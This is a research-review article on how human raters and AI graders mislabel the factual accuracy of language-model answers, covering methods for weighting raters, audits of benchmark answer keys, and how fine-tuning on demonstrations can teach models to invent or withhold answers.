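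Agreement of 75% is also lower than it sounds. If most claims are true, two careless judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time. For example, two judges who each flag 10% of claims at random will agree on 82%. In every disagreement, one side flagged the claim and the other didn't, so one of them was wrong. With 75% agreement, the shares of claims flagged by the people and by the grader must therefore add up to at least 25%.

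### Tests with search engines and other tools

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, studied comparisons between answers, the format developers use to train reward models. A small OpenAI model wrote two long factual answers to each question, and the researchers added mistakes to one. Three people without special expertise then compared each pair. They called 18% of the pairs a tie. When they did choose a winner, they chose the answer without the added mistakes 76.8% of the time, which is about 63% of all cases once ties are included.

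The researchers gave their tools to AI graders, not to these people. The fact-checking tool broke an answer into single facts and searched the web for each one. When GPT-4o was simply told to pick the better text, it chose correctly 63% of the time, and the tool raised that to 81%. Most of that improvement was possible without the tool, because a more detailed instruction to write its own answer first brought GPT-4o to 78%. Adding the tool to that instruction gained only two more points.

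On difficult programming problems, the tool mattered much more. Given only the same detailed instruction, the grader preferred the correct program in just 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Being able to run the code raised that to 72%. The wrong programs were all written by GPT-4, and the researchers suspect that the graders favored a style like their own, so AI graders too may reject a correct answer because it looks unfamiliar.

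Asking raters to choose between an answer with planted mistakes and one without them can't isolate false alarms, where a rater doubts a true statement. Someone who prefers the answer with the mistakes may have overlooked them, doubted a true statement in the other answer, or just liked the writing better. All three produce the same preference label in the training data.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, asked 40 participants to correct answers in Chinese written by language models. Half could use Google and half could use GPT-4o with web search. The researchers found no significant difference in speed or thoroughness, although they had expected GPT-4o to improve both. Participants in both groups took about an hour for 15 answers and deleted similar amounts of text.

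The answers came from an existing dataset in which earlier annotators, using Wikipedia, had highlighted the words they thought were false. One answer correctly described the director Andrei Konchalovsky as a producer, but at least half of the annotators had highlighted part of the word "producer", even though this fact takes seconds to look up.

Liu and colleagues concluded that correcting an answer works better than highlighting, because people who made corrections marked more text as false and agreed with one another more. The higher agreement is an advantage, but the study had no gold labels to show whether the extra text they marked was false. A method that made people more suspicious of true statements would also have led them to mark more text.

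### Wrong labels in published data

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for rater errors in four finished datasets. Each example in these datasets pairs a source text with a second text and a label for whether the two are consistent. The researchers had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 label 160 examples from each dataset. Where the models disagreed with the published label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the label or the models' answers.

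| Type of text | Published labels that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Replies in a dialogue | 21.2% |
| Summaries of news articles | 16.9% |
| Claims checked against Wikipedia | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 6.2% |

In total, 84 of the 640 labels were wrong, or 13%. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers did not recheck labels that the models agreed with. The dialogue and summary labels contained errors even though they came from majority votes among three trained annotators. When the researchers scored GPT-4 against the corrected labels, its accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, because many of its apparent mistakes had been annotator errors.

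Some of the errors were consistent texts labeled inconsistent, and others were the reverse. One source reported that the British government and the National Health Service had set up a coronavirus isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital. The second text paraphrased this accurately but was labeled inconsistent. In another example, the second text turned a man's twin into his "twin father", and the annotators labeled it consistent. Nahum and colleagues do not report how many of the 84 errors were of each type.

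Raters doing this work seem to miss errors more often than they flag correct text. When the two researchers discussed their disagreements, 69% of the label changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one had spotted something the other had overlooked. Crowd workers who labeled some of the same examples also leaned heavily toward marking them consistent. This pattern makes sense when the source is on the screen and the error may be a single word. It may not hold for unfamiliar claims with no source, where raters can't confirm the true ones.

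Raters have similar trouble with longer sources. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators for a dataset called TRIVIA+. The annotators compared each sentence of an answer with reference material of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

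Here too, the errors seem partly systematic. If two people are each right 77% of the time and err independently, then with two possible labels they should be right 92% of the time when they agree. These annotators had four labels, so two of them would be even less likely to choose the same wrong one by chance, and their expected accuracy when they agree is above 92%.

Chen and colleagues then labeled a whole answer unfaithful if any sentence in it was. This standard practice multiplies false alarms. If 5% of supported sentences still carry a wrong flag after voting, an answer of ten supported sentences has about a 40% chance of being labeled a hallucination. The researchers also point out that even a perfect annotator would flag some true statements, because the labels record only whether the reference supports a statement.

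### How many of the errors are false alarms

The figures for human raters are strikingly close together, but they measure different things, and none of them is a false-alarm rate:

| Study | What people judged | Result | Information on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Truth of single sentences | 75.1% correct | Overall accuracy only |
| OpenAI | Truth of single claims | 75% agreement with an AI grader | Overall agreement only |
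| Findeis and colleagues | Better of two answers | 76.8% correct, excluding ties | Overall accuracy only |
| Chen and colleagues | Reference support | About 77% correct | Overall accuracy only |
| Nahum and colleagues | Reference support | 6% to 21% of labels wrong | Examples, but no count |
| Liu and colleagues | Truth of words in an answer | No gold labels | One example |

The first of these comes closest to the question, because its raters judged truth and had no answer key. Its overall error rate can at least set limits. If q is the share of sentences that are true, a the share of true sentences that raters flag, and m the share of false sentences that they pass, then

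error rate = q·a + (1 − q)·m

Jain and colleagues report an error rate of 24.9% for single raters, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives separate rates for sentences the gold labels marked true and those they marked false. If 80% of the sentences were true, raters who missed 20% of the false ones must have wrongly flagged 26% of the true ones. That figure would be 19% if they missed half of the false sentences and 11% if they missed 80%. Depending on how many they missed, it could be anywhere from 6% to 31%. Under the same assumption, someone who marked every sentence "accurate" without reading it would have had an error rate of 20%, lower than the average rater's.

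The breakdown by whether the AI was right doesn't narrow this down, since the AI can be right about a false sentence as well as a true one. The scoring complicates it further, because raters had more options than "accurate" and "inaccurate". For a sentence that was in fact accurate, this is how the researchers scored them:

| Rater's answer | Scored as | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Correct |
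| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | False alarm |
| Unsupported | Inaccurate | False alarm |
| Disputed | Inaccurate | False alarm |
| Can't confidently assess | Wrong | An error, but not a flag |

A rater who searched, found nothing and answered "unsupported" therefore counts as having called a true sentence false. The instructions said a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, so strictly this rater should have chosen "accurate". But with "unsupported" on the form, some raters will have used it for claims they couldn't confirm. Scoring ties as "inaccurate" similarly adds false alarms to the majority vote but never missed errors.

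Counting "Can't confidently assess" as an error, by contrast, makes the raters look worse than they were. Someone who chose it had flagged nothing, and a developer could have discarded the rating in training. Part of the 24.9% is therefore neither a false alarm nor a missed error.

These choices are reasonable for comparing people with an AI grader that always answered "accurate" or "inaccurate", and developers do the same when they reduce a detailed form to one label before training. But the false-alarm rate then depends partly on the form, and a study that kept "unsupported" separate could find a much lower rate.

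The age of the sentences also matters. If the same raters checked a better model's answers, a larger share of the answers they flagged as false would be true.

The hardest problem is that the gold labels are human judgments too. Jain and colleagues looked through some of them and found them very accurate, and for sentences about algae they probably are. But if the trained raters had searched for the railway station's obscure architect, found nothing and marked a true sentence about him inaccurate, the study would penalize a Prolific worker who recognized his name and accepted the sentence, and would count other workers' false alarms as correct answers.

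## When experts and crowds of raters disagree

If a crowd worker correctly accepts the local architect's name and a trained fact-checker rejects it, the developer has to choose which label to train on. Most developers would keep the fact-checker's, which is a sensible default because trained people catch many errors that others miss, but here it would produce a false alarm. A majority vote would also produce a false alarm if most of the crowd credited the famous architect.

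### Tone and first impressions

In an early comparison, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either very assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rate.

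The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The crowd reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the models' normal tone, while the researchers reported fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, but their tone apparently made the crowd workers suspicious.

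Another test by Hosking and colleagues suggests more directly that raters flag errors that aren't there. The researchers mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant but should have been about as accurate as the rest, and the researchers had told raters to judge factual errors regardless of the request. Raters still marked them as false more often. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression of an answer, which then affects their other judgments.

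The models are now old, and the researchers acknowledged that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. But later work also found that crowd workers' error marks are unreliable. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowd workers who had passed a qualification task marked errors in computer-generated text. The researchers rechecked 108 of these marks and judged only 45.3% of them correct. Some of the rest may have pointed to a real problem but described it wrongly.

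### Medical answers

*But it sounded confident* measures how often people reject accurate medical advice, a false-alarm rate missing from the studies of paid fact-checkers. In the study, 115 people read medical advice from a chatbot and said whether they thought it was accurate. Across the ten accurate pieces of advice, 75% of responses accepted the advice, 11% were neutral and 14% rejected it. The rejection rate ranged from 3.5% for an answer about chest pain to almost 30% for one about a child with a high fever. People also accepted some bad advice. Of those who rated an inaccurate answer about chest pain, 42% rejected it and 27% accepted it.

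These participants judged the advice as users, and paid raters with time to search might do better. The participants' 14% is also an average over common complaints, which most people know something about.

One might expect specialists to flag fewer correct answers and more false ones. Their total number of flags could then go up or down, depending on how good the answers are. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience looked for factual errors in answers to questions about medication, 70 from a chatbot and 70 from physicians:

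| Evaluator | Chatbot answers flagged | Physicians' answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The expert found the most errors in both sets, which suggests that the others missed some. But the advanced evaluator flagged fewer chatbot answers than the beginner did. The beginner may have raised more false alarms, or the advanced evaluator may have missed more errors, but we can't tell which without gold labels.

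In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, a study of answers about inflammatory bowel disease, specialists scored the answers 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, while clinicians from other fields scored them 3.96. If the specialists were right, the other clinicians doubted correct information. Part of the gap may come from stricter marking, because the non-specialists also gave lower scores for how easy the answers were to understand (4.21 against 4.50).

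Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, compared labels on chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical jobs and AI researchers made the first pass. GPT-5 then looked for errors they might have missed. Where these judgments conflicted, or there was some other sign of a missed error, the researchers sent the passage to a medical expert and to a fact-checker. For the 834 passages they sent, the first pass compared with the later judgments as follows:

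| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Both found an error | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Neither found an error | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Only the first pass found an error | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Only the later judge found an error | 70.3% | 63.6% |

Missed errors far outnumber false alarms in this table, but the medical experts still overruled about 16% of the first-pass flags, and the fact-checkers overruled about 29%. The researchers chose passages that already showed signs of an error, so the figures do not describe chatbot answers in general. The later judges also read comments describing the supposed errors before finishing their judgments, which may have led them to find more errors.

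The experts sometimes disagreed with one another too. When two medical experts judged the same passage, they disagreed in 22 of 114 cases, and two fact-checkers disagreed in 66 of 203. So whether a first-pass flag counted as a false alarm depended partly on who reviewed it.

### Ambiguous questions and unknown answers

Sometimes the experts disagree because the question has no single right answer. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked whether each text fitted a given category. The three researchers, all PhD students with political science training, labeled the texts using the same written rules as 165 crowd workers and 13 language models.

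Recent models agreed with the PhD students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less. But the same texts tended to divide all three groups, and clearer rules increased agreement among the students and between the students and the models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the rules, and that a human label should not automatically be treated as correct. They propose using disagreement among models to find the texts that people should review and the rules that need rewriting.

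This is good advice for a developer whose raters disagree about what "hallucination" means. It helps less with the railway station, where the question is clear and the raters don't know the answer. The study also measured agreement, not accuracy, and people and models can agree on a mistake, especially if the models learned it from text that people wrote.

### Why more votes can make labels worse

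A majority vote cancels out mistakes only if raters are usually right about the question at hand. Suppose five people judge a claim independently and each has a 40% chance of being right. The majority is right with probability

10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.32

When raters are right 40% of the time, their majority vote is less accurate than one rater chosen at random. Adding raters makes the vote even less accurate, because the share who are right gets closer to 40%, which is short of a majority.

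Now suppose that 70% of claims are easy, with each rater 90% likely to be right, while the other 30% are about obscure facts and each rater has the same 40% chance as before. A single rater is then right 75% of the time overall. Majority votes give:

| Raters per claim | Easy claims | Obscure claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 32% | 79% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | 15% | 75% |
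| 101 | Nearly 100% | 2% | 71% |

Five votes help a little, much as voting did in the DeepMind study, though that study doesn't show whether its sentences divided this way. If they did, a developer who collected more votes to increase the small gain would eventually lose it.

### Weighting raters by skill

One alternative is to give more weight to raters who know more, but credentials can be a misleading way to identify them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as English-language experts were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers and 80.8% for local students with expertise in English. The researchers think the recruitment site's description probably did not make clear that "expertise" meant expertise in linguistics.

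Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate skill from the ratings themselves, without gold labels. Several people must rate many of the same answers. For true/false marks, the method works like this:

1. Give each answer a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's marks with these labels to estimate how often that rater flags true answers and passes false ones.
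3. Use the estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is true, giving more weight to more reliable raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

If a rater is right with probability p on both true and false answers, their vote gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero.

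It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing the truth. The information comes from how often raters agree. Let c = 2p − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. If two raters make independent errors, then

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = c₁ × c₂

Take a specialist and two generalists. The specialist agrees with each generalist on 58% of answers, and the generalists agree with each other on 52%. The right-hand products are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For the specialist,

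c² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

so c = 0.8 and p = 90%. The same calculation gives 60% for each generalist. When both generalists flag an answer that the specialist passes, the weights are 0.81 against 2.20, and the specialist wins. If true and false answers are equally common, the specialist is right in 80% of these disputes.

This weighting can recover a truth known only to a minority of raters only if their ratings of other answers have given them enough weight. Raters must also be better than chance overall. Agreement rates alone can't establish this, because the three raters would agree just as often if they were all wrong as often as the calculation estimates they are right. Each rater's accuracy must also be roughly the same from one answer to the next. A cardiologist's accuracy on heart disease is little guide to their accuracy on railway architecture, so a developer would need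 separate estimates for different subjects.

The assumption that raters make independent errors is the most likely to fail. Suppose the generalists are still right only 60% of the time but share most of their misconceptions, so they agree with each other on 90% of answers. Each still agrees with the specialist on 58%. The same formula now gives an estimated accuracy of about 95% for the generalists and 59% for the specialist. The generalists' shared errors raise their estimated accuracy, so the specialist gets too little weight to outvote them.

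### The answer that is more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that does not need a record of past ratings. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if few people gave it.

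Suppose ten raters say who designed the station:

| Raters | Own answer | Predicted share for the local architect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Famous architect | 9% |
| 3 | Local architect | 20% |

On average, raters predict that about 12% of raters will name the local architect, but 30% do, so the method chooses him. The three raters who name him know his name is obscure, so they expect to be outnumbered. The other seven expect almost everyone to share their view.

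An example with two possibilities shows why it works. Suppose the raters know that 30% of people would name the local architect if he had designed the station, and that 5% would name him by mistake if he had not, but they don't know whether he did. Each rater's best prediction of the share who name him is then between 5% and 30%, depending on how likely they think it is that he designed the station. Unless everyone is certain of the truth, the average prediction is also between those figures. The actual share is therefore above the average prediction if he designed the station and below it if he did not.

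The argument requires raters to answer honestly and share an accurate idea of how common each belief would be in each case. There must also be enough raters for the proportions to be stable, and some must have real information. In tests on subjects including US state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

The method can fail on conspiracy theories. Suppose 10% of raters believe a false one and predict that 20% of people will agree with them, while everyone else predicts 3%. The average prediction is under 5%, so the false belief is more popular than predicted and the method selects it. The people who reject the theory have underestimated how many others believe it, which violates the assumption about shared knowledge.

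A developer could use skill weighting on ordinary ratings if enough of them overlap. The second method needs an extra question for every claim, which would cost more. Neither method can recover a fact that no rater knows.

### Experts in and out of their fields

A company that hires lawyers to judge legal answers can get poor labels. In *LegalBench.PT* (2025), lawyers answered sets of questions drawn at random from different areas of Portuguese law. They usually scored closer to Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, the weaker models in the comparison, than to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some did worse than all four. The researchers attributed some wrong answers to distraction, and some questions allowed more than one interpretation. Lawyers also specialize, so a tax lawyer may not remember much family law.

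Experts working alone can be poor at checking claims, even in their own fields. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists and had AI systems write long research reports on questions the specialists had chosen. Each specialist had published in the field as a first author and picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The claims included hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists' full pay depended on passing them. They got 60.8% of the tests right.

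Four out of five of these hidden claims were false or unsupported, so someone who rejected everything would have been right about 80% of the time. The specialists must have missed about 24% of the false or unsupported claims if they rejected every true one, and 49% if they accepted every true one. The figure is therefore strong evidence that they missed many errors, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how often they rejected true claims.

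*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of experts' false alarms. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months each year compiling the states' unemployment insurance laws. The researchers used 1,647 yes/no questions based on this compilation to test STARA, an AI research tool that some of them had helped build. STARA scored 83%, and 181 of its "yes" answers contradicted the attorneys.

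When the researchers read the statutes, many of these answers turned out to be correct. For example, the attorneys listed ten states that let unemployed people start a business while still receiving benefits. STARA found nine, plus five more. After corrections, its accuracy rose to 92%, and the share of its "yes" answers that were right rose from 76% to 94%. Those percentages imply that roughly three in four of the 181 disputed answers were right. The disputed answers had been scored as wrong because they were missing from the attorneys' incomplete list, not because the attorneys had rejected them individually.

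The 92% may be a little too high. Afane and colleagues corrected only cases where STARA and the attorneys disagreed, so any mistakes they shared still count as correct. A few corrections were also matters of judgment. Two of the five extra states had passed a law allowing such a program but were not running one.

### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test advanced AI models. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used people and AI to check the exam's chemistry and biology questions against published literature. It found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

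The exam's makers replied in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The estimate was 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. Most of the gap between the makers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% could therefore come from how much agreement each required before calling an answer wrong. The makers called their measure "expert disagreement", which doesn't specify whether the reviewer or the answer key was mistaken.

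Both sets of figures are high for questions written by specialists. One reason is that reviewers had only about five minutes per question, too little to work through a difficult one. Another is that the makers kept only questions that leading models had failed, to keep the exam hard. A correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so this filter also kept faulty questions. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, which models never match, and models solve 80% of the sound questions. Of every 100 submissions, 5 faulty questions and 19 sound ones survive, so about 21% of the finished exam has a wrong key.

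Other researchers have since gone through more of the exam:

| Review | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | 15.4% expert disagreement |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% expert disagreement |
| *HLE-Verified* | All 2,500 | 27% passed unchanged, 46% revised, 28% unresolved |
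| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16 answers wrong or physically impossible |

The largest review is *HLE-Verified* (2026), by Zhai, Wang and colleagues, a project of Alibaba and its Qwen AI team. They revised 1,143 questions and left 689 as uncertain. The revised questions include some whose answers were right but whose explanations were faulty. The physics review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), covered only text questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

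One of the corrected questions is about a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the larger model accepts a draft if both models are the same. It always does, so the correct acceptance rate is exactly 1. The original key said less than 1 because computer hardware can introduce tiny numerical differences, so a model that understood the method would have been marked wrong.

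On text questions where the reviewers had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models gained about 30 to 40 points. Some of the gain comes from repairing questions that nobody could have answered as written. Some gain was also to be expected because the reviewers used leading models' answers to help decide which questions looked suspicious. Experts made the final decision, but a mistake shared by models and experts could have survived the review.

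### Letting new evidence reopen a label

Huang and colleagues propose making corrections like these routine. In their procedure, an AI checker that disagrees with the current label must submit its own verdict and evidence. An expert compares these with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The researchers score the AI only after this step, so it isn't penalized for disagreeing with a label that the expert has since changed.

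The specialists who had scored 60.8% on the hidden claims then tried the procedure. Over four rounds, with better AI checkers each time, accuracy on those claims rose to 90.9%. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims again, but it is large enough to suggest that experts are much better at judging a specific dispute than at finding errors on their own.

Less knowledgeable raters might not benefit as much from AI help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people made medical diagnoses with help from an AI. The AI's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice.

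The procedure also reopens a label only when the AI checker disagrees with it. If the expert and the checker both attribute the station to the famous architect, the wrong label stays, and a model that correctly names the local architect is still marked wrong.

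## What a model learns from demonstrations by people with different knowledge

Raters can't mark a model's true claims as false when they are writing answers for it to imitate. But if a rater and the model know different things, even entirely accurate answers can teach the model to make things up or to withhold what it knows.

### How copying teaches a model when to answer

The argument has five steps:

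1. Training on a demonstration makes the writer's words more likely after that question. The model learns what the writer said, and also that questions like this get an answer, with a certain amount of detail and confidence.
2. Whether the writer answered or wrote "I don't know" depended on what the writer knew.
3. The writer doesn't know what the model knows, and so can't adjust the answer to suit it.
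4. If the writer knew the answer and the model doesn't, the model learns to answer confidently without knowing.
5. If the writer didn't know and the model does, the model learns to hold back.

Suppose the writer always knows who designed a station and always names someone. The model gives one candidate a 40% chance and two others 30% each. Since the writer never says "I don't know", the best imitation never does either. If h stands for what the writer might know, the model reproduces

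P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) · P(h), summed over every possible h

The model in effect picks one possibility at random, in proportion to its probability, and states it as established fact. If its estimates are sound, it names the right architect about a third of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34).

A model that knows more than the person it copies gathers information it doesn't need, because the person needed it, and then discards it so that its decision is as poor as the person's. For example, a model that is good at mental arithmetic will use a calculator as often as the person it copies, who is bad at it. This is usually less dangerous than making things up, but it wastes effort and can lead developers to underestimate the model.

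*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) traces versions of the argument back to at least 2021. It became better known through a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, by John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead developer of ChatGPT (covered in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). The Decoder reported that he described the pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning, the further training that follows, as teaching it how to use the graph. If the graph includes the genre of *Star Wars*, a demonstration that answers "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to state what it knows. But a demonstration that correctly names the Han Solo spin-off film, "Solo", teaches the model to answer without knowing if the graph lacks that title. Schulman added that training on incorrect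 answers can make a model withhold information. He expected the same problem when a small model copies a larger one, because the two know different things.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expanded on the lecture and limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes summaries and stories. A model trained to copy an answer it doesn't know might memorize that answer, which does no harm, or it might generalize and learn to make things up. Goldberg discussed withholding known answers mainly in a passage on training a model to copy GPT's answers, where the model may learn to abstain on questions that it could answer but GPT could not. Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", but only experiments can show whether a model memorizes or generalizes.

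### One question, two writers

Suppose a developer asks two people to write an answer to the railway station question. A railway historian names the local architect, and a generalist writes "I don't know." Both are honest, but what each answer teaches depends on the model:

| | Model knows the architect | Model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Historian names him | State what you know | Name someone anyway |
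| Generalist writes "I don't know" | Hold back | Admit ignorance |

Having a writer who knows as much as the model doesn't help unless they know the same things. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and what one knows is unrelated to what the other knows. Both will know 36 of the answers, only the writer will know 24, only the model will know another 24, and neither will know 16. The 48 demonstrations on questions that only one of them can answer will teach the wrong lesson.

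If the model can't tell which questions the writer would know, it imitates the writer best by saying "I don't know" to 40% of questions, whether or not it knows the answer. On 100 new questions of the same kind, it answers 36 of the 60 it knows, withholds the other 24 answers, and invents answers to 24 of the 40 it doesn't know. In practice, people and models both tend to know famous facts, so the mismatch is probably smaller.

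### InstructGPT as a counterexample

One commenter under Goldberg's essay objected that InstructGPT's results suggest the opposite. In a chart by Ouyang and colleagues, models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and models further trained with reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that the chart combines results from models of different sizes, and that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only in the largest model.

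A better reply is that the chart covers tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, which Goldberg had excluded. TruthfulQA is a fairer test because its questions come without a source. For the largest models, with the standard prompt, the results were:

| Model | True answers | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 3% |
| Trained on demonstrations only | 52% | 27% | 24% |
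| InstructGPT, with reinforcement learning | 71% | 69% | 2% |

On a test of popular misconceptions, training a model to copy demonstrations reduced its false answers from 72% to 49%, so this training doesn't always make a model invent more. However, nearly all of the improvement came from answers that were true but uninformative. That looks more like holding back than inventing, although the test doesn't show whether the model knew the answers it failed to give. The result also shows little about how the model handles obscure facts.

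### Adding the missing fact

Other commenters objected that fine-tuning can add the missing fact if it changes all of the model's weights (its internal numbers). A model that has learned the title "Solo" is no longer making it up. They thought Schulman's account applied only if training adjusted just the last few layers and left the stored facts alone. One of them doubted that the facts would stay unchanged even then.

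Gekhman and colleagues first tested what PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, already knew by collecting 170 answers to each of a set of short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned all the model's weights on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other people and places.

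The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when its accuracy on separate questions was highest, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. Across all the training runs, a simple formula fitted the results well:

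test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. The formula gives 44.2% if the training facts were all known and the model has learned them all, and 28.6% if they were all unknown and it has learned them all. The damage also spread to types of question that were not in the training set, though the effect there was less than half as large. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

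Full fine-tuning can add the missing fact, as the commenters said, but it damages other knowledge. Stopping early prevents most of the damage but leaves most of the new facts unlearned.

### Forgetting or a habit of guessing

These results support the copying argument less strongly than they may seem to, because the argument is about what a model says when it doesn't know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues measured whether it still answered correctly when it did know. After 50 training passes on only facts it didn't know, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had previously answered most reliably. They thought it had learned to give ungrounded answers, but acknowledged that it might have forgotten the facts.

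Forgetting now looks like the better explanation for the decline. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the decline in newer models, then taught a model up to a million invented facts, each saying that a made-up location was in a real country. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. At a million facts, the realistic names had lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4.

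The damage depended on how closely the model's internal representation of the new name resembled those of real cities. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for codes, by 3.8 and 7.2 points for two mixtures of name and code, and by 10.3 points for realistic names. A general habit of guessing should have done similar damage with codes and realistic names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently also pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

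In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the parts of a model that combine information from different words. The model learned just 1% of the new facts and still answered 93% of the old questions correctly, compared with 78% when they updated all the weights. So training on answers the model didn't know did little harm to its existing knowledge unless it learned them. The commenters had expected training to do harm when it failed to add the facts.

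This does not rule out a habit of guessing. A model can tell a code from a city's name, so it could learn to guess about codes without guessing about Milan. The accuracy tests also covered real places the model already knew, but under the copying argument, it would make up facts about real places it doesn't know.

### What models say when they don't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a group of training questions individually can still reduce its loss by learning one blind guess for all of them, which is the overall mix of their answers. It should then use the same guess on other unfamiliar questions.

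Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a multiple-choice training set that differed only in the answers to unfamiliar questions. In the first, those answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved toward choosing all four answers equally often, while the model trained on the second moved toward B and C. The models must therefore have learned how to guess from the unfamiliar examples.

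Kang and colleagues then used trivia questions that required a written answer, with three sets of training labels:

| Training labels | Effect as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| The true answer if familiar, "I don't know" if not | More "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" on random questions, in the same proportion | No change in how often the model abstained |

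The top row corresponds to a writer who knows everything, and the model did invent answers when it lacked the knowledge. A second model, Mistral 7B, behaved similarly. These experiments changed only a small set of added weights, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning would have the same effect.

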